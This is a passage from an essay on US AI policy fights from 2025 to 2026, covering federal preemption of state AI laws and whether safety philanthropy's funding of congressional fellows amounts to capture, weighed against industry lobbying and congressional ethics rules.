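Nine days after Scalise's remark, on 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order instead. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. States with those laws would lose some broadband funding. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports opposition from both parties, including from Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who said an executive order "can't block states".

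He was right that the order had limited legal force. Only Congress can preempt state laws, as Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026) explains. By May the task force existed, but the Commerce Department's review and related work at two other agencies had stalled, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

Even so, the order may have had an effect in Colorado. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had both sued over the state's 2024 AI law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The timing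 fits the theory that the lawsuits pressured the state into weakening its law, but it also fits the state changing its mind for other reasons. If the lawsuits caused the change, industry benefited from having an ally in the White House, which is the advantage that mattered most in Baumgartner's study.

The campaign in Congress continued after the order. In March 2026 Republicans planned a third attempt at preemption, through a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. Supporters now had to offer something in return. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, told Roll Call that the main objection to the 2025 proposal had been that "you can't preempt something with nothing".

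In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would freeze state rules for three years, but only those on how companies build AI models. In return, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans and undergo audits, and they could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft also set aside $300 million for a federal office to oversee them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

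These duties resemble what safety groups had been asking for, so industry's main goal had become tied to its opponents' goals. Whether that is a victory for the safety side depends on how strong the federal rules would be compared with the state laws they replaced, and on what happens after three years, when both the federal duties and the freeze would expire.

The bill that followed, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new obligations for developers in just three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. All three are central to the safety movement's programme, and California's SB 53 already covers risk transparency. In November Trahan proposed leaving states more power. Under her "floor preemption", the federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does.

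Meanwhile, the industry's position was getting worse. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom said in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption", because states kept passing different laws. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027.

Congress had still not passed a preemption law by early December 2026. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel that month at which Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association said companies wanted a harmonised national approach and that preemption "for its own sake" was not the aim. Trahan's version would not achieve this, because companies would still have to follow stricter state rules, much as they do now, and would also have federal duties.

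## Does the difference in scale or scrutiny rebut the capture charge?

Comparing safety philanthropy's spending with industry's can rebut only part of the capture charge, because critics in 2023 made several claims. They said that safety money dominates AI policy, that a donor creates a conflict of interest by paying congressional staff who work on its issue, that the donors' agenda helps the leading AI companies, and that the money pushed other concerns aside. The comparison weakens the claim about dominance, hardly affects the one about conflicts of interest, and could even strengthen the one about helping the leading companies.

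### Does safety money dominate AI policy?

Written out, the argument is short.

1. Safety donors supply most of the money that pays people to influence AI policy.
2. Whoever supplies most of that money largely controls the policy.
3. So safety donors largely control AI policy.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a former effective altruist, made the best-known remark in support of it. "The money is overwhelmingly lopsided," he told Politico for *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, its late-2023 follow-up to the article on Open Philanthropy. Politico explained that he meant support for AI-specific fellows and staff members, which is a small part of what anyone spends on AI policy.

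In that narrow sense he was roughly right at the time. Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows. Companies supplied about 35% of the money for the six fellows in the AAAS cohort, the equivalent of about two fellows, and two fellowships at the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation carried the names of Google and Facebook. Safety money therefore funded at least three times as many fellows as company money if those last two count, and nearly six times as many if they don't. The companies were far ahead on lobbying.

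Which count to use depends on whether fellows and lobbyists do the same job. Travis Moore, the founder of TechCongress, told Bordelon that he once had to work out a congressman's position on a cybersecurity bill. Nobody in Congress could answer his technical questions, so he took them to a big technology company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable". Because the company did the job of a staff expert, counting only fellows overstates the safety donors' share of the expertise that reaches Congress. But a fellow works in the office every day as part of the senator's team, and no lobbyist does, so counting a lobbying dollar as equal to a fellowship dollar probably understates that share.

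Hanson also said that technology people who disagreed with effective altruists had no funding or organisations to make their case. That was a fair description of open opponents of safety rules in 2023, but it is out of date now that Leading the Future exists.

The premise about control is weaker than the premise about money, since the richer side in a lobbying fight wins little more often than the poorer one. Critics need evidence of control that does not depend on the size of anyone's budget, and *DC vs. Silicon Valley* contains some. According to Politico, RAND "played a crucial role in drafting" President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, months after its grants from Open Philanthropy. This is a better argument than Hanson's remark, because it connects a funder, a grantee and a policy that took effect. But capture means steering policy repeatedly, and this was one order, which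 Trump revoked in January 2025. The same article contains evidence of failure, as Hanson had heard that effective altruists were "having trouble getting through" because people found them arrogant and their requests enormous.

The scale argument is therefore a good answer to the claim that safety donors control AI policy because they have the most money, but it does not answer the narrower claim that, in 2023, they paid for more of Congress's borrowed AI specialists than the companies did.

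### Is it a conflict of interest to pay staff who work on the donor's issue?

Tim Stretton of POGO objected to Horizon's fellowship on different grounds.

1. Congressional fellows should not work on issues in which whoever pays them has a policy interest.
2. Open Philanthropy paid for Horizon's fellows and had a policy interest in AI.
3. Some of those fellows worked on AI policy.
4. So they had a conflict of interest.

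The capture charge doesn't depend on how much Open Philanthropy spent or on what anyone else did. It would be just as strong if companies had paid for a thousand fellows. Scale matters only in deciding how to respond, because an ethics office with little time should start with the largest conflicts.

Defenders do better when they attack the premises of the capture charge. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, did not challenge those premises when he denied any financial motive. He answered only Stretton's further objection, reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that fellows should not draft laws their backers might gain from.

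Remco Zwetsloot of Horizon said that its fellowship did not pursue policy goals or screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) reports that Horizon also turns down donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that fellows had worked on auditing AI tools for equity and on technology infrastructure in Africa, which would mean that they do not all work on extinction risk. However, an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 stated that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in catastrophic risks. The document is weak evidence of screening, because it also stated that the fellowship valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

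These replies are about control, but conflict-of-interest rules exist largely for cases where nobody gives instructions. The strongest reply is to reject the principle itself. People seldom pay for fellows in subjects they don't care about, so a strict version of Stretton's rule would remove most outside experts from Congress. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Bordelon that outside fellowships were an "essential pathway" for recruiting specialists, given how little money offices have. Anyone who makes this reply accepts that there is a conflict of interest but thinks the expertise is worth it. That may well be right, but it doesn't depend on the companies' spending.

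### Does the donors' agenda help the leading companies?

Deborah Raji's objection to licensing was about its effects, so it does not require anyone to have bad motives.

1. Safety donors fund experts who want the government to license developers of advanced AI.
2. Only a few leading companies could cope with a licensing system.
3. Licensing would therefore protect those companies from competition.
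4. So the donors' money serves the leading companies, whatever the donors intend.

"It concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further," Raji told Politico. If she is right, industry money does not weaken the capture charge, because the companies that wanted a licence and the donors who supported one were on the same side. A critic should therefore add their spending together.

Hardly any industry money belongs in that sum for 2023, though. OpenAI's chief executive asked for licensing, but the company spent only about $260,000 on lobbying that year. Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed licensing. In December, Meta and IBM started a consortium to promote open-source AI, and IBM's Chris Padilla said open-source developers believed in "a cabal" against them. The following year, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. That is some evidence that leading companies do not think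 safety rules benefit them, although a company might prefer no rule even to one that would hurt its rivals more than itself.

Raji's argument depends mostly on what a licence would cost, and for whom. Levine answered that small developers would be exempt. Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year. That is 2% of the budget of a company spending $1 billion a year on its models, but 50% of the budget of a startup spending $40 million. An exempt startup would pay nothing until it tried to build a model as powerful as the leaders'. By then it may be spending close to $1 billion a year itself, so with a good exemption the fee would not be much of a barrier.

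A regulator's power to refuse or delay a licence could be a much bigger obstacle, as it was for would-be airlines in Stigler's example. Levine's reply does not address this, and the size of the obstacle would depend on how Congress wrote the law.

Hanson thought that many effective altruists would accept some concentration, because they consider "fewer players who are more carefully watched" safer. Spending totals cannot settle that disagreement about what the public interest requires. Companies also have their own reasons to support rules. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said that once voters want regulation, a chief executive's best remaining move is "to place yourself in the driver's seat". On her account, the companies would try to write the rules even if no foundation had ever funded AI policy.

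### Did the money push other concerns aside?

1. Congress can give AI only so much attention.
2. Safety donors' money moved some of that attention to catastrophic risk.
3. Without the money, Congress would have done more about bias, privacy and copyright.
4. So the money displaced those concerns.

Relative scale matters to the third premise. Companies also have reasons to keep rules on bias and privacy off the agenda. If they spent much more on preventing such rules than donors spent on drawing attention to catastrophic risk, company spending is the more likely explanation for why Congress passed none, though both could have contributed.

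But the comparison with industry leaves out civil rights and privacy advocates. If safety donors drew attention away from them, the relevant comparison is between the donors and the advocates, and Raji thought the advocates were badly outmatched. Representative Ted Lieu told Politico that very few people were asking him to regulate facial recognition because of bias. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, an ally of the effective altruists, answered that "literally billions of dollars" had gone into diversity politics. His figure covers far more than AI, so it misleads in the same way as counting all of Meta's lobbying as AI lobbying.

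### When is "they do it too" a fair reply?

Levine and Zwetsloot reply that other groups also place fellows in Congress. Logicians call this kind of reply *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too", and usually class it as a fallacy. Whether it is one here depends on what the speaker concludes from it.

It is a fallacy to conclude from another organisation's conflict of interest that Horizon did nothing wrong, since both can have the same conflict. The scale argument is the same fallacy when someone uses it against Stretton's objection.

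The comparison is fair when the accusation is itself comparative. Someone who calls safety donors dominant or unusually influential is also making a claim about other funders, and the only way to check it is to look at those funders. The comparison is also fair as a demand for a single standard. If a critic wants Congress to stop accepting Horizon's fellows but keep those whom Microsoft and OpenAI help to pay for, a defender can reasonably ask what principle separates them. The defender then has to accept that a common standard may go against Horizon too. Neither Levine nor Zwetsloot is on record as proposing such a standard.

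Defenders also say that critics are selective. Some plainly are, including David Sacks, but their motives don't make their accusations false. Selectivity does make counts of links or articles less reliable as evidence, because they partly measure where reporters looked. That weakens the claim that safety donors dominate, but not the claim that a particular fellow has a conflict of interest.

POGO is also hard to call selective. Years before Horizon existed, its researchers reviewed Senate forms on outside-paid fellows dating from 1988 to 2016. According to POGO, about 16% of the forms omitted the source of the fellow's pay and about 17% omitted the amount. A 2018 follow-up of 630 more forms still found potential conflicts of interest.

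### The same rules for Horizon and AAAS

The Senate already has a disclosure rule that applies to both programmes. A senator who hosts a fellow for more than four weeks must publicly report who pays the fellow and how much, at the start of the fellowship, every quarter and at the end, according to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*. The rule covers every source of pay except the federal government, and the Senate Ethics Committee's (2021) guide for office managers gives a foundation as its example of a sponsor.

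Suppose a senator hosted one fellow from each programme. A literal reading of the rule would probably let the senator write "Horizon" on one form and "AAAS" on the other, so people reading the forms would not learn about Open Philanthropy or Microsoft. The rule has the same gap for both programmes because each has an intermediary between the donors and the fellow.

A stricter rule could require the names of the donors behind the intermediary. Horizon could easily have complied for 2023, when Good Ventures supplied about 99% of the grants to Horizon that Grantable records. For 2024, about 95% of the recorded money came from unnamed donors through two large charities, so Horizon would have to identify those donors or give up the money. AAAS has named five companies and their combined share, but it would still have to say what each one gave and identify the foundations and individuals who gave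 most of the rest.

The rules on what fellows may work on are less even-handed, as the table shows by applying the current wording to the 2023 fellows.

| Rule | Horizon | AAAS cohort on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Senate: no work on a funder's interests if one company, individual or industry "primarily" funds the fellow | Possibly barred from AI work, since Good Ventures gave 99% | Probably allowed, since the companies gave about 35% |
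| Senate, in a later answer on the same page: no work on the interests of the entity that funds the programme | Barred if a policy aim counts as an interest | Barred if part-funders count |
| House: no duties that benefit the sponsor "directly or indirectly" | Unclear if donors behind the sponsor count | The same, but all six fellows were in the Senate |

The programme with the industry money does better under the first of these rules. The result is the same if 2022 is included, because Good Ventures supplied 64% of Horizon's recorded grants for 2022 and 2023 together. A defender could answer that Good Ventures is a foundation, and the rule lists only companies, individuals and industries. That defence is weak because one couple provides the foundation's money. A defender could better argue that "interest" means a financial interest, since the committee's page does not define the word. The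 committee also says that its guidance depends on the facts of each case, so outsiders can't be sure how it would rule.

The House's wording comes from a 1990 letter in the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022). The letter traces the rule to a commission that asked in 1977 whether a private corporation or anyone else should pay for the House's official business, and concluded "no". Fellowships are an exception if they mainly educate the fellow and give special interests no undue advantage. But the House does not require its members to report who pays for fellowships, so it cannot track the money, according to POGO's *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*. Horizon had a fellow on the House Science Committee in 2023, and no public form would have shown even Horizon's name.

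Stretton objected to both programmes and used the words "conflict of interest" about each. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of Congress's ethics office, asked for full disclosure of who was behind Horizon's fellows and compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobbying group using a foundation to supply foreign policy staff. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute criticised the companies' money. Zach Graves called company logos on fellows unethical but described programmes such as AAAS's as a valuable stopgap. Zwetsloot defended Horizon and had given AAAS $150,000, so his support for such programmes was consistent.

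Politico's two articles quote nobody who condemned one programme and approved of the other. But the sample is tiny, and Politico's reporters mostly asked different people about each programme, so a person's silence about the other programme doesn't show what they thought of it.

The fellows are hard to sort by funder. In a talk, Wagstaff (2026), who advised Senator Mark Kelly as one of the six AAAS fellows, said that one colleague had been at Google, another at Microsoft and Meta, and a third at GovAI, an Open Philanthropy grantee. AAAS also hired quickly. Wagstaff interviewed on 15 August 2023, received an offer three days later and flew to Washington on 30 August.

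### Does philanthropic money offset industry money?

Defenders also argue that safety donors do good because industry spends so much. Companies brief congressional offices that have no experts of their own, and outside fellows help those offices see what the companies have left out. Transformer quotes Hammond's example of Nvidia, which has plenty of chip experts but a view of the rules on selling chips that is "obviously prejudiced by their revenue strategy". Travis Moore said that fellows who understand technology are "firmer checks on special interests". A fellow can do this without wanting any particular law, so Zwetsloot's claims that Horizon has no policy goals and that it helps offices resist lobbying are consistent.

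Industry and safety-philanthropy spending offset each other only when they support opposing positions on the same question. They often do on chip exports, since Nvidia wants to sell more and many effective altruists want tighter controls. In 2023, the safety donors' grantees and OpenAI pushed in the same direction on licensing. Neither industry nor the donors spent much supporting new rules on biased algorithms, so there was nothing to offset.

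At the end of 2023, Senator Mike Rounds's office had both an AI fellow paid for by Open Philanthropy and one from the company-backed cohort. In December Rounds told reporters that he did not want to put significant brakes on American AI companies while China raced ahead, and that the thought of AI-assisted biological war kept him up at night. He may have held both views before either fellow arrived, but they are what one would expect if each group of funders had got its point across without cancelling out the other's.

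Stretton's rule would exclude both fellows, because each has a conflict of interest even if the conflicts point in different directions. The offsetting argument better supports Congress hiring its own experts. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, welcomes outside fellows but asks why Congress leans on private money when it "can just hire it itself". He also complained that fellows usually leave within a year or two. Travis Moore said that two-thirds of TechCongress's fellows want to stay in Congress and just under a third manage to. Zwetsloot agrees that fellowships are no long-term solution. But until Congress pays for enough staff, refusing philanthropic money would leave more offices depending on the companies.

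### Are donors without a commercial stake different?

Defenders say that only companies can capture policy in the ordinary sense, because companies want rules that make them money while safety donors give money away. Even the movement's critics tend to accept its sincerity. Lieu, who was unsure that AI posed an existential threat, said of those who warn about it, "I believe that they believe what they're saying."

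In 2023 the donors were not fully separate from the industry. Open Philanthropy's senior officer for AI governance, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board, though Levine said he had no financial interest in the company. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had just joined the trust that oversees Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put his Anthropic returns into philanthropy, so he would not get richer if the company did well, but his foundation would have more to spend. A judge who owned shares in a company would still have to withdraw from its case after promising the profits to charity. Still, profit does not explain Moskovitz's actions well, since anyone who mainly wanted money could have kept it.

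The most serious reply is that donors can act in good faith and still be unelected and wrong. Their sincerity does little to protect the public, and it may make their mistakes harder to spot, because a foundation's interest is less obvious than a company's. Hardly anyone can punish a foundation for a bad judgement the way customers and shareholders can punish a company.

The word "unelected" is the weakest part of this reply. Raji, POGO and the American Civil Liberties Union are unelected too, and the senators who host fellows still make the decisions. The complaint has force only if the donor hides its role or has far more money than others seeking the same officials' attention. Whether the donors are wrong depends on how dangerous AI is. Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy conceded to Politico that there was "genuine and important expert disagreement" about this, and argued that data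 on catastrophes is bound to be scarce because they haven't happened yet. If he is right about the danger, the influence that critics call capture served the public.

Large donors can also distort the evidence that would show whether they are mistaken. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, said that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed researchers to describe problems as catastrophic to win grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre replied that its work on large biological threats long predated the foundation's first grant and was not about existential risks. Other researchers would criticise the movement to Politico only anonymously, for fear of losing funding. A donor, whether a foundation or a company, can have this effect without asking for a particular result, because grantees can guess what the donor would like to hear. For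 the study of catastrophic AI risk, the relevant measure of scale is a donor's share of the field's funding, and in 2025 Coefficient Giving still supplied most of the philanthropic money for AI safety.
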